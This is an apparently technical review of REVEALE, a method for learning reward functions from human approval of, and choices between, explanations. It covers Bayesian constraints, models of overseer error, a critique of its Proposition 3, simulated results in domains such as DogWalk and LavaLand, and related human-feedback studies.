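An overseer who can't distinguish between the two explanations in step 5 can ask for more alternatives. *REVEALE*, an earlier workshop paper by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, also lets the overseer give no further feedback after a rejection. In that version, the learner records the best reward function so far, judged by how well it fits the rankings and how closely its explanations match the overseer's feedback.

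The feedback enters the posterior as one more factor:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) · P(D | R) · P(R).

P(R) and P(D | R) are the prior and the likelihood of the rankings, as before. The new factor, P(C | R), does not involve D because an explanation depends only on the reward function. Mahmud and colleagues give it the same positive value for every reward function that satisfies all the constraints in C, and zero for every other. If the overseer approved or supplied explanation E at test state s, the constraint is

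distance(E, X_R(s)) = 0,

where X_R(s) is the explanation that R produces at s. In other words, R must produce exactly the explanation in the store. A choice between two explanations gives a looser constraint, which requires only that R's explanation be closer to the one the overseer picked. Reward functions that satisfy every constraint keep their probabilities relative to one another, so the rankings still decide which of them comes out on top.

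### What counts as a solution

A solution must belong to both Δ(D), the set of reward functions that fit all the rankings, and Δ(X), the set whose explanations the overseer approves at every test state. An optimal solution is one that comes closest to what the overseer wants. For the car, Δ(D) contains R1 to R4. If the overseer would approve only R3's explanation, R3 is the only solution among the four.

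The rankings matter even when the overseer judges explanations perfectly. An overseer who saw only saliency maps would approve both R3 and its opposite, which rewards the car for driving on. But the opposite gets every ranking wrong, so it lies outside Δ(D).

Mahmud and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that, as β grows without limit, the posterior probability of every reward function that is not a solution goes to zero. By definition, P(C | R) is zero for any reward function outside Δ(X). If a reward function reverses a ranking, the Bradley-Terry probability of that ranking falls towards zero as β rises, which takes P(D | R) to zero too.

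The proof sketch omits a small exception for ties. A reward of zero everywhere gives each ranking a probability of 0.5 however large β becomes, so no finite number of rankings fully rules it out. In practice, the overseer would reject the explanation for this reward, which is a list of zeros.

A solution can still differ from the intended reward, because Proposition 1 guarantees only that it agrees with the rankings and the approvals. For example, a gradient test at 45 km/h could not distinguish a reward function that never penalizes speed from one that penalizes it only above 50 km/h.

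Proposition 2, from the previous section, has no such gap. It shows that a single correct gradient explanation removes all ambiguity about a linear reward, because the gradient of a linear reward is its list of weights. Mahmud and colleagues assume here that all the rankings and feedback are correct, and that the overseer and the learner measure similarity in the same way.

The algorithm stores an approval in the same form as written-out weights, so a single approval fixes all the weights, up to a common scale, even though it looks much less demanding to give. Testing more states adds little in the linear case, because the feature scores are the same at every state and only the reward beside them changes.

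### How much a yes or a no rules out

Suppose R1 to R4 each have a probability of 1/4, and the learner explains R2. The overseer sees that the dog has no weight of its own and rejects the explanation. If this rejection rules out R2, the probabilities of the other three rise to 1/3 each. If the learner had instead explained R3 and the overseer had approved, the probability of R3 would have risen to 1.

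This difference grows with the number of candidates. Among a thousand equally likely reward functions with different explanations, a yes rules out 999 and a no rules out one. When the weights can take any value, a no rules out one set of proportions among infinitely many, which leaves the volume of remaining reward functions unchanged. REVEALE therefore has to ask another question after a no.

The formulas give a rejection alone even less effect. They turn approved explanations, supplied explanations and pairwise choices into constraints, but include no constraint for a rejection without further feedback. If the overseer rejected an explanation and added nothing, C and the most probable reward function would stay the same, so the learner would offer the same explanation again. The definition of Δ(X) does exclude the rejected function, and the proof of Proposition 1 relies on this, so an implementation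 should add the missing constraint.

To learn more from a rejection, a program needs some idea of what the person would have preferred. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret many kinds of feedback as choices between options, some of which the person never states. They treat punishing a robot as choosing the behaviour the person expected over the behaviour the robot produced, so the robot has to guess what the person expected. REVEALE avoids this guess by showing an actual alternative. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead names the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

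### One mistaken approval

Under this rule, a mistaken approval permanently rules out the intended reward. Suppose the learner explains R1, and the overseer, thinking mainly of pedestrians, approves it without noticing that it gives dogs no weight. R1 now has a probability of 1, and R3, the intended reward, has a probability of 0. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so no later evidence can raise R3's above zero. Even ten thousand recordings of drivers stopping for lone dogs would leave both probabilities unchanged.

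If the overseer notices the error and supplies R3's explanation at the next test state, the result is no better, because C then contains two constraints that no reward function can satisfy together. Every candidate gets a probability of zero, so the posterior is no longer defined.

Even a sensible approval can rule out the intended weights. Suppose the intended weights for a pedestrian, a dog, both together and a harmless object are (−2, −2, +2, 0), and the learner shows (−2, −1.5, +1.5, 0). Most overseers would approve, since pedestrians and dogs both count and harmless objects don't. They mean that the explanation is close enough, but the algorithm records it as exactly right and so excludes the intended weights. The car would probably drive acceptably in this case. But when weights are continuous, a learned weight will almost never match the intended one exactly, so the algorithm will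 overstate the accuracy of nearly every explanation that overseers approve.

Jeon and colleagues derive such hard rules from probabilistic ones. For each kind of feedback they consider, people usually choose the better option in the probabilistic version and always choose it in the strict version, which is the limit as β goes to infinity. REVEALE uses a strict rule for explanations, even though its formula for ranked trajectories allows for mistakes at any finite β.

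### Allowing for mistakes

A learner can instead assume that each answer is correct with some probability c. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, did this for people who label a game-playing program's actions as right or wrong. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is the best action, considered separately from the other actions, is

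c^Δ / (c^Δ + (1 − c)^Δ).

With c = 0.9, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.9, and two give 0.988. One label of each kind gives 0.5, so a later label can cancel an earlier mistaken one.

The same reasoning works for explanations. Suppose an overseer gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and rejects R2's explanation. If R2 were the intended reward, a no would have a probability of 0.1, and if one of the others were, it would have a probability of 0.9. R2's new probability is therefore

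0.25 × 0.1 / (0.25 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.9) ≈ 0.036,

and R1, R3 and R4 rise to 0.321 each. This is close to the strict result of 0 and 1/3, so allowing for mistakes costs little when the overseer is right.

It makes more difference when the overseer is wrong. The table shows what happens if the overseer first approves R1's explanation by mistake and then rejects it on later viewings.

| Answers to R1's explanation | R1 | R2, R3 and R4, each |
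|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| Yes, no | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Yes, no, no | 0.036 | 0.321 |

The overseer can correct the mistake only if the learner queries the overseer again, so REVEALE would also need a different stopping rule. Its current algorithm stops as soon as every explanation has been approved. A learner that allowed for 10% errors and started with four equally likely candidates would need three approvals in a row to become 99% sure of one, so allowing for mistakes takes more of the overseer's time.

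Griffith and colleagues compared their method, which allows for human error, with three others that did not. In a small version of Pac-Man where 55% of the simulated labels were correct, the other three earned less reward than a program that received no human feedback. Their method did about as well as that program because it gave such unreliable labels little weight.

To do this, the method needs a value for how reliable the labels are. *Policy Shaping* supplied the correct value of c, which a real learner would have to estimate. If overseers actually erred 40% of the time, one rejection should leave R2 at 0.18, five times the figure for 10% errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), eight simulated trainers gave correct feedback between 20% and 90% of the time. A program that estimated each trainer's reliability clearly outperformed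 one that used a fixed value of 80% for everyone. With an accurate estimate, feedback from a trainer who is always wrong can be as useful as feedback from one who is always right.

The formula also treats mistakes as independent. Griffith and colleagues assume that the person knows the right answer and that noise sometimes corrupts it before it reaches the program. But an overseer who misunderstands what a feature score means may make the same mistake every time. Five mistaken approvals of R1 would raise its probability above 0.9999, so the tolerant rule would be wrong and almost as certain as the strict one. Experiments are needed to measure how often people misjudge explanations. According to *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025), the first formal protocol in the theory of learning from feature-based corrections dates from 2018, and a 2020 extension covers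 teachers who do not always follow the protocol.

REVEALE already has a softer rule, though Mahmud and colleagues introduced it for another reason. When the reward function is a neural network or has many features, searching for one that satisfies every strict constraint takes too much computation. The workshop paper therefore replaces the all-or-nothing factor with one that rises smoothly with similarity. For an approved or supplied explanation E, it is

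P(C | R) ∝ exp(λ · similarity(X_R(s), E)).

The feedback has no effect when λ is zero and counts for more as λ increases. The next table compares the three rules after a mistaken approval of R1. It uses the DogWalk weights from the previous section, cosine similarity and λ = 5.

| Rule | R1 | R2 | R3 (intended) | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% errors | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
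| Similarity | 0.827 | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.068 |

The similarity rule keeps R3 as a candidate and gives it some credit because its explanation, like the approved one, penalizes driving on when a pedestrian is present. This rule suits an overseer whose yes means "close enough". R2 gets almost no credit because its explanation has no score in common with R1's.

For neural networks, the later conference paper turns the same idea into a loss. The network learns to minimize its errors on the ranked trajectories plus λ times the distance between its explanations and those in the store. This loss has the same form as that of Ross and colleagues, with one term for answers and one for reasons. Mahmud and colleagues use λ to balance the two terms during training, not to measure the overseer's reliability as c does. Someone who wanted the soft rule to protect against human error would therefore have to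 choose λ with that in mind.

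## What does a choice between two explanations add?

After a rejection, the overseer compares the rejected explanation with an alternative and picks the one closer to the right reasons. The learner then discards every reward function under which the other explanation would have been closer.

### How a choice divides the reward functions

If the overseer picks explanation A over explanation B at test state s, Mahmud and colleagues require the learned reward function R to satisfy

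distance(A, X_R(s)) < distance(B, X_R(s)),

where X_R(s) is the explanation that R itself produces. If R were the intended reward, X_R(s) would be the correct explanation, and an overseer who knew this would pick whichever option resembled it more.

For a linear reward, the gradient explanation is just the list of weights, w. With cosine similarity as the measure of closeness, the constraint becomes

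w · (a − b) > 0,

where a and b are the two explanations rescaled to length 1, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The weights for which this sum is exactly zero form a plane through the origin, or a line if there are only two weights. The choice eliminates everything on one side of it.

Ranking two trajectories also cuts the space of weights with a plane, but the recorded situations limit where that plane can lie. In the earlier example, where w_p is the weight for driving past a pedestrian and w_d the weight for driving past a dog, the rankings established only that w_p + w_d < 0, which leaves 180° of possible directions for (w_p, w_d). Suppose the intended weights are (−5, −5) and the learner asks the overseer to choose between them and (−10, 0). If the overseer picks (−5, −5), 112.5° of directions remain. If the overseer then prefers (−5, −5) to (0,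 −10), only 45° remain.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that unlimited feedback about behaviour in a single environment can leave a reward function ambiguous. But two explanations can differ in any feature of the reward function, including one that never varies on its own in the data.

Choices also tend to split the candidates more evenly than yes-or-no questions do. With the thousand candidates from the previous section, a learner that asked for approval of one candidate at a time would need about 500 questions on average. If each choice ruled out half of the remaining candidates, ten choices would be enough.

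### When both explanations are wrong

A choice is only a relative judgement. Suppose the intended reward is R3, which stops for pedestrians or dogs, but the learner shows explanations based on R1 (pedestrians only) and R2 (only pedestrians with dogs). The overseer might pick R1's as the lesser error. Under REVEALE's strict rule, approving R1's explanation would eliminate R3 permanently, but preferring it to R2's leaves R3 possible. With the DogWalk weights, this choice requires only that the weight for a pedestrian and dog together be higher than the weight for a pedestrian, which is true of R1, R3 and R4. However, the learner doesn't find out from the choice whether R1's explanation is acceptable, so it still has to ask for approval in the next round.

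The assumption that the overseer and the learner measure similarity in the same way matters most when neither explanation is right. For example, an overseer who wants R2 might have to choose between the explanations of R1 and R3. They might reasonably pick R3's because it is the only one that gives any score to a pedestrian and dog together. But that score is +2, while R2's is −2. By cosine similarity, R2's explanation is closer to R1's (0) than to R3's (−0.58), so the learner would rule out R2, the reward the overseer wanted.

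### Two choices about the car

In the previous section, an overseer with a 10% error rate rejected R2's explanation, which left R2 with a probability of 0.036 and R1, R3 and R4 with 0.321 each. REVEALE would now show the rejected explanation again, beside an alternative. That question would be wasted here, because picking R3's explanation over R2's would only rule out R2 a second time. Suppose the learner instead shows the explanations of R1 and R3, and the overseer prefers R3's.

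An overseer who wanted R3 would make this choice 90% of the time. So would one who wanted R4, which agrees with R3 about pedestrians and dogs. An overseer who wanted R1 would make it only by mistake, 10% of the time. For R2, a reasonable simplification is even odds, because both explanations are wrong. R3's new probability is then

0.321 × 0.9 / (0.321 × 0.1 + 0.036 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.321 × 0.9) ≈ 0.46.

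| | R1 | R2 | R3 (intended) | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the rejection of R2 | 0.321 | 0.036 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| After choosing R3 over R1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| After also choosing R3 over R4 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

The first choice nearly eliminates R1 but can't separate R3 from R4, which also stops for plastic bags. Some displays score only the features present in the situation, and on these R3 and R4 would look identical for a pedestrian with a dog. To separate them, the overseer would need a test state that contains a harmless object, which the recorded data might not include.

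A full gradient explanation also lists absent features, so it shows a score of 0 for harmless objects under R3 and −2 under R4. The overseer can then choose between the two directly, as in the last row of the table (which assumes even odds for both R1 and R2). But they would have to consider a score for something that isn't in the scene.

### Allowing for noisy choices

A fixed error rate of 10% is a crude assumption, because people are more likely to make mistakes when two options are similar. The standard way to allow for this is the reward-rational choice model of Jeon and colleagues, which gives the probability that a person picks option c from a set of options as

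P(c | R) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′))).

The sum runs over all the options c′. The function ψ, called the grounding, translates each option into behaviour that the reward function can score. For a choice between two trajectories, ψ leaves them unchanged and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for options that are good enough on average. A person with lower standards has a smaller β. The learner can easily combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying the probabilities of all the answers, and each kind of answer can have its own β.

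An explanation is not a behaviour, so it has no reward for the formula to use. One solution is to replace the reward with the similarity S between each option and the explanation that R would give:

P(A over B | R) = exp(αS_A) / (exp(αS_A) + exp(αS_B)).

Here α has the role of β. With cosine similarity and α = 5, an overseer who wants R3 would prefer its explanation to R1's 89% of the time, but to R4's only 66% of the time, because the explanations of R3 and R4 are more alike. The choice of R3 over R4 is therefore weaker evidence than it was under the fixed error rate. After both choices, R3 has a probability of 0.62 and R4 has 0.31, compared with 0.83 and 0.09 before. This may be too cautious. The cosine similarity between R3 and R4 is high (0.87), but many people would immediately notice that one of them penalizes driving over a plastic bag.

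Overseers also differ in how carefully they choose. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each person a separate β, between −1 and 1, and estimates it together with the rewards. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse option.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that when the same person pays close attention to some pairs and little to others, a Bradley-Terry model can reverse the order of two options even if the majority is right about every pair. Suppose overseers compare three explanations, A, B and C, with each pair shown equally often. They prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 99% of the time. Every majority supports the order A, B, C. But when pairs are shown equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their total wins, so it puts B first, with 148 wins in every 200 comparisons to A's 111. The model treats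 the near-even results for A as evidence of small differences in quality, when the overseers may not have looked closely.

The wording of the question matters too, because people may like an explanation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write explanations that help people judge whether an AI wrote a text. When they trained it to make correct human decisions more likely, people judged 63.8% of the texts correctly, more than 8 percentage points better than with explanations trained on human preferences. This training was possible because Shu and colleagues knew who had written each text. In reward learning, nobody can look up the intended reward, so the learner depends on the overseer's choice. It should at least ask which explanation is closer to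 the overseer's own reasons, rather than which one the overseer likes better.

### The loss for neural networks

When the reward function is a neural network, REVEALE turns each choice into a term in the training loss:

L_E = −log[exp(−αD₁) / (exp(−αD₁) + exp(−αD₂))].

D₁ is the distance from the network's current explanation to the one the overseer chose, and D₂ is the distance to the other. The expression in square brackets is the noisy-choice formula with distances in place of similarities, so minimizing the loss makes the overseer's choices as probable as possible. Training adds this loss, weighted by λ, to the loss for the ranked trajectories, as it does with approved explanations.

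With α = 5, the loss is 0.13 when the network's explanation lies 0.2 from the chosen explanation and 0.6 from the other. The loss is 0.69 if the two distances are equal and 2.13 if they are swapped.

Mahmud and colleagues adapted this loss from image recognition, where Sohn, in *Improved Deep Metric Learning with Multi-class N-pair Loss Objective*, used a more general version. The older triplet loss works with three pictures, such as two of the same car model and one of a different model. It trains a network to represent the matching pictures as closer together than the mismatched ones. In its usual form it is

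max(0, D₁ − D₂ + m),

which falls to zero once the matching picture is closer by a margin of m. Sohn's loss can compare the matching picture with many mismatched ones at once. With a single mismatched picture, it is a smooth form of the triplet loss that gets ever closer to zero without reaching it.

In REVEALE, the strict constraint treats all reward functions on the correct side of the plane alike, but the smooth loss is lower for some than for others. Mahmud and colleagues use straight-line distance for neural networks, which makes the loss lowest when the network reproduces the chosen explanation exactly or overshoots it in the direction away from the rejected one. If both explanations were wrong, training therefore moves the network towards the less wrong of the two. The ranked trajectories can't always correct this, since a wrong explanation may come from a reward function that fits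 all of them. Further choices may be needed to move the network away from the wrong explanation.

### Do seven choices remove 99% of the ambiguity?

Proposition 3 of Mahmud and colleagues estimates how much a series of choices can achieve. To remove x% of the ambiguity about a linear reward, on average, it is enough for the overseer to choose between

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random pairs of gradient explanations. By this formula, 4 choices would remove 90% of the ambiguity, 7 would remove 99% and 10 would remove 99.9%, regardless of the number of features.

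Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) derived the formula for rankings of trajectories in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They reason that each random plane removes half of the remaining wrong reward functions, so k planes leave a share of 1/2ᵏ. This is true of the first plane, but for later ones their proof assumes that every wrong reward function is equally likely to be eliminated. But a reward function that almost matches the intended one leads to the same answer on almost every question, so it is much harder to eliminate than one that is completely wrong.

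A short calculation, which appears in neither paper, shows how much this matters. Let w\* be the intended weights and θ the angle between w\* and some other candidate. Correct answers always keep w\*, so a choice eliminates the candidate only if the plane passes between the two. A random plane does so with probability θ/π, with θ in radians. The candidate therefore survives k choices with probability

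(1 − θ/π)ᵏ,

and the expected share of ambiguity left is the average of this expression over all candidates.

For every candidate at angle θ there is an opposite one at π − θ, so the average of 1 − θ/π is one half, which confirms the formula for a single choice. For two or more choices, the average of the k-th powers is always greater than the k-th power of the average, by Jensen's inequality. So 1/2ᵏ is a lower limit on the ambiguity that remains, and Proposition 3 overstates how much ambiguity the choices remove. With two features and candidates spread evenly over a disc, all angles are equally likely and the average of the k-th powers is 1/(k + 1). Seven choices then leave 12.5% of the ambiguity, rather than the roughly 1% given by 1/2ᵏ.

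| | Ambiguity left after 7 choices | Choices needed to leave 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 3 | 0.8% | 7 |
| 2 features | 12.5% | 99 |
| 3 features | 6.3% | 21 |
| 10 features | 1.7% | 9 |

The formula becomes more accurate as features are added, because most candidates then lie nearly at right angles to w\*, and a random plane eliminates about half of those. But volume also becomes a less useful measure. A ten-dimensional shape with 1% of the volume of another can still be 63% as wide in every direction, since 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01. With ten features, a cone centered on w\* that contains 1% of all candidates extends 47° in every direction. In DogWalk, R3 and R4 are only 30° apart, yet they lead to different decisions about whether to stop for a plastic bag. Removing 99% of the ambiguity could therefore leave reward functions that produce quite different behavior from the intended one.

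Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may not be random, as the proof requires. In the two-feature case, non-random explanations help. REVEALE draws its alternatives from the posterior, so the planes fall between reward functions that are still plausible and keep cutting the remaining region. If both explanations come from that region, a similar calculation leaves about 2% after seven choices, averaged over the possible intended weights, which is much closer to the result in Proposition 3.

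All these figures assume that every answer is correct. An overseer with a 10% error rate would get seven choices in a row right only 48% of the time, so a learner that relies on several choices needs a noisy model like the one above.

### Choosing between reward functions

A person could also choose between reward functions by looking at the behaviour they produce. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with Alice, who is designing an assistant that books flights. She wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the assistant picks the best flight in the training data, a nonstop one for $7. The assistant never wrongly picked an overnight flight in that data, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize them.

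The learner can ask Alice to choose between two flawed reward functions that both ignore stops. One would make the assistant book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither, but she prefers the $8 flight, so the learner can infer that overnight flights need a penalty. If Alice had only named the best reward function from the full list, the learner would not have learned how she ranks the others. With four candidates, naming the best one has four possible outcomes, while pairwise choices can reveal any of the 24 possible orders.

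Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers in two tasks, choosing among 100 flights and navigating a grid of hot and cold objects. Picking from the full list of 10,000 reward functions worked better at first, but after as few as five questions, picking from small random sets led to better performance in new environments. The learner also inferred a nonlinear reward function with hundreds of interactions between features by asking only about linear ones. No real designers took part, and Mindermann and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to compare two reward functions that lead to very different kinds of bad behaviour.

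The method uses the reward-rational choice model, and ψ maps each reward function to the behaviour it produces in the training environment. This would be a serious weakness for the self-driving car, because a designer who watched it meet a pedestrian with dogs would have no basis for choosing among R1 to R4. Mindermann and colleagues point out the same limit for lava that is absent from the training environment. REVEALE's explanations can show a weight for lava even when the environment contains none.

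Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tries to overcome this limit by collecting environments the learner meets in use, some with new features. The person answers the same question separately for each environment in a batch. Meanwhile, the learner plans cautiously, for example by judging each situation by the lowest of several plausible rewards. This method lets the learner find out about lava once it has come across some, whereas an explanation could expose the error beforehand.

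*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a single reward function that a person wrote and learns a correction to it from preferences. The training favours corrections that lower rewards that were too high. This method could fix R1's failure to penalize driving past a dog, but only if some comparison exposed that failure.

### Asking which feature mattered

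A learner can also ask the overseer for a reason without offering one of its own. In the feature queries of Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, a person compares two trajectories and then names the feature most responsible for their preference. In the form that Basu and colleagues fitted to people's answers, the probability of naming feature f is

P(f | w) = exp(β|w_f · ΔΦ_f|) / Σ exp(β|w_i · ΔΦ_i|),

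where w_f is the weight of the feature, ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two trajectories in that feature, and the sum runs over all features. People are therefore most likely to name a feature that carries a lot of weight and differs a lot between the trajectories.

When a pedestrian crosses with a dog, an overseer might compare the car stopping with it driving on, and then say that the dog mattered most. With the DogWalk weights and β = 1, this answer has a probability of 0.32 under each of R3 and R4, and 0.10 under each of R1 and R2. If all four objectives started at a probability of 0.25, the answer would raise R3 and R4 to 0.38 each. The recorded rankings could not have produced this change, although the situation is the same.

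But the overseer can name only one feature in reply. Under R3, the pedestrian and the dog carry the same weight, so an overseer who wants R3 is equally likely to name either one. Naming the pedestrian would raise R1 to 0.49 and lower R3 to 0.22. In REVEALE, the overseer sees scores for both features and doesn't have to single one out. Mahmud and colleagues add that feature queries work only for linear rewards, while their method extends to neural networks.

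Basu and colleagues also tried feature queries with ten students, who answered 20 questions with feature queries and 20 without. The researchers trained one simulated car on each set of answers and showed the students how both would drive in ten new situations. The students preferred the car trained with feature queries 74% of the time.

Users could also skip a feature query by saying they didn't know. In simulations with one set of true weights, the probability of the correct weights after 40 questions was 0.016 with this option and 0.012 without it. But when the learner also took possible skips into account in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues suspect that their method for choosing questions works badly with this more realistic model of the user.

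In a small pilot study, people also compared trajectories more reliably when they answered feature queries. The estimated β for their comparisons was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without. If one trajectory is better by 0.5, these values correspond to choosing it 94% and 69% of the time. Thinking about reasons may have helped, and most participants believed that it did. But the algorithm also selected pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare. If that was the cause, REVEALE's overseers should also choose more reliably when two explanations differ in only one or two scores.

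## Has this feedback corrected learners in experiments?

Feedback on explanations has corrected learners in simulations. Choices between explanations repaired most of the damage done by misleading data, although the simulated overseer never made a mistake. Fewer experiments have involved people, and most of those tested slightly different feedback, such as judging plans or giving new demonstrations.

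### Five domains with misleading data

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated domains where the training data could lead a learner to the wrong reward function.

| Domain | What the learner should do | What was misleading in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Stay out of the water | Water was always in the same grid squares |
| DogWalk | Stop for pedestrians and for dogs | Dogs appeared only with people |
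| LavaLand | Reach a goal without crossing lava | There was no lava |
| AVNav | Choose safe and comfortable roads | Roads with good phone reception also had bad accident records |
| CoinRush | Collect coins and avoid enemies | Coins and enemies always had the same colours |

The reward was a weighted sum of features in WaterWorld, DogWalk and LavaLand. It was nonlinear in AVNav and CoinRush, where the learner used a four-layer neural network. Mahmud and colleagues generated the trajectories by solving training problems imperfectly. The test problems had different starting points, and their risky areas were in new places. The results are averages over 60 random seeds, each with its own dataset. The feedback came from the intended reward and was always correct.

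For comparison, the researchers also trained learners on ranked trajectories alone. They used the Bayesian method of Brown and colleagues that REVEALE builds on for weighted sums, and a related method, TREX, for neural networks.

Collecting more trajectories helped only up to a point. Mahmud and colleagues increased the dataset from 2 to 2,048 trajectories and measured how often the learned reward function picked the better of two trajectories from the test problems. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 128 trajectories for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks, just as more rankings of the same kind added nothing in the earlier example with two weights. All the learners ranked their own training trajectories almost perfectly, so checking them against those trajectories would not have revealed the problem.

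The researchers then kept the number of trajectories at 128 or 1,024 and varied the number of choices between explanations from 2 to 512. Accuracy peaked at 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks. By Proposition 3, seven choices should remove 99% of the ambiguity, far fewer than the 64 for weighted sums, although accuracy and ambiguity are different measures.

### How much reward the learners earned

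What a learner does with its reward function matters more than how accurately it ranks trajectories. Mahmud and colleagues therefore computed a policy from each learned reward function and measured the true reward the policy earned in the test problems. The table shows the average true reward with 64 or 256 choices between explanations.

| Domain | No explanations | Choices between saliency maps | Choices between LIME explanations | Choices between gradients | Optimum |
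|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −4.41 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.11 | 29.34 |

Choices between gradients closed at least 99% of the gap to the optimum in every domain except AVNav, where they closed 68%. In WaterWorld, the learner without explanations had often attached the penalty to particular grid squares instead of to water. A learner that does this walks into water when the water is in different squares.

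AVNav was harder. Even when the simulated overseer wrote out the correct gradients, the average rose only to −4.08, probably because a gradient describes a nonlinear reward only near the test state. The feedback still prevented the worst failures in AVNav. The lowest reward in any run was −24.0 without explanations and −4.7 with choices between gradients.

A learner can earn a high average reward and still fail sometimes, so Mahmud and colleagues also counted how often the learners avoided water, lava, pedestrians and dogs. With gradients or LIME, the learners behaved safely in WaterWorld and LavaLand. In DogWalk, they still ran into risky situations about 11% of the time after choices between explanations, although their average reward was almost optimal. In CoinRush, learners earned an average of 29.11 after choices between gradients, but the worst run earned only 17.7.

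Choices between LIME explanations did better in CoinRush, where even the worst run earned 29.3, and worse in AVNav. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that errors spread further with LIME because each explanation draws on many neighbouring situations. When the overseer supplied exact LIME scores, the AVNav average rose from −5.07 to −4.29.

### When explanations made the learner worse

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that REVEALE ranks trajectories more accurately than the older methods "with any explanation", but the improvement does not always extend to reward. In DogWalk, choices between saliency maps lowered the average reward from −4.19 to −15.6, and the worst result from −6.8 to −23.0.

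Overseer error did not cause this result, because perfect saliency maps also gave −15.6. Saliency maps don't show whether a feature counts for or against an action, so the feedback established only that dogs matter. A car that ignores dogs hits only those that happen to be in its way, whereas a car that has learned to value driving past dogs may seek them out. This could explain why partial information did more harm than none.

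In LavaLand, saliency maps raised the learner's average performance but did not make it safe. They worked as well as the other explanations in WaterWorld, where the learner only had to identify the penalized feature. An overseer who wants to use saliency maps therefore needs to know that the trajectories already show whether each feature is rewarded or penalized.

### What the simulations leave open

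Besides never making mistakes, the simulated overseer had the advantage of knowing the intended reward exactly and judging which explanation was closer by the same similarity measure the learner used. The learner's features also included everything that mattered, such as whether a dog was present, but a real overseer might care about something the features leave out.

The comparison also favours REVEALE because the other learners received only trajectories, and the plateau shows that more trajectories of the same kind would not have helped them. But the experiments do not compare feedback on explanations with other targeted feedback, such as the feature queries of Basu and colleagues or a few staged encounters with a lone dog. They therefore show that feedback on explanations can supply the missing information, but not that it is the most efficient way to get it.

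In a later paper, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein present REVEALE as a case study within a broader proposal to have a person or program judge both a system's behaviour and its explanations. They call such checks simple and effective for non-experts, but report no new experiments or user trials, so the paper does not fill these gaps. They plan to work on explanations in ordinary language and guarantees that allow for overseers who make mistakes.

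### Related experiments with people

Several other teams have tested related kinds of feedback from people. Yuan, Gao and colleagues asked people to judge robots' plans (*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, 2022), and Merker and colleagues asked people for new demonstrations. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) and *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), people responded to a model's statements about their own preferences, which makes these two studies closer to REVEALE.

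| Study | What people saw | How they answered | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Robots' plans, with or without explanations | Accepted or rejected each plan | 135 |
| Merker and colleagues | The feature a robot was unsure about | Gave new demonstrations | 12 |
| Blair and colleagues | A model's guesses about their reasons | Replied in their own words | 30 |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | A model's inferences from their choices | Approved, removed or adjusted each inference | 899, including control groups |

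### Accepting and rejecting robots' plans

In the game designed by Yuan and colleagues, a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map. The team has four goals: to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect resources. At the start, the game assigns the commander a set of priorities, such as one dominant goal or two equally important ones. The scouts don't know these priorities and begin by weighting each goal at 25%. In each round, every scout proposes a path, which the commander accepts or rejects.

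The scouts learn from these answers in two ways. The first is a literal reading, in which people tend to accept plans that serve their priorities. If θ is the list of four weights, the probability of a yes to plan i is

P(yes | θ) = exp(β₁ θ·f_i) / (exp(β₁ θ·f_i) + exp(β₁ θ·f_not i)).

Here f_i describes how well the team would do on the four goals if it followed the plan, and f_not i how well it would do if it did not. This is the same kind of choice model as the Bradley-Terry formula. The scouts adjust θ to make the answers they received more probable.

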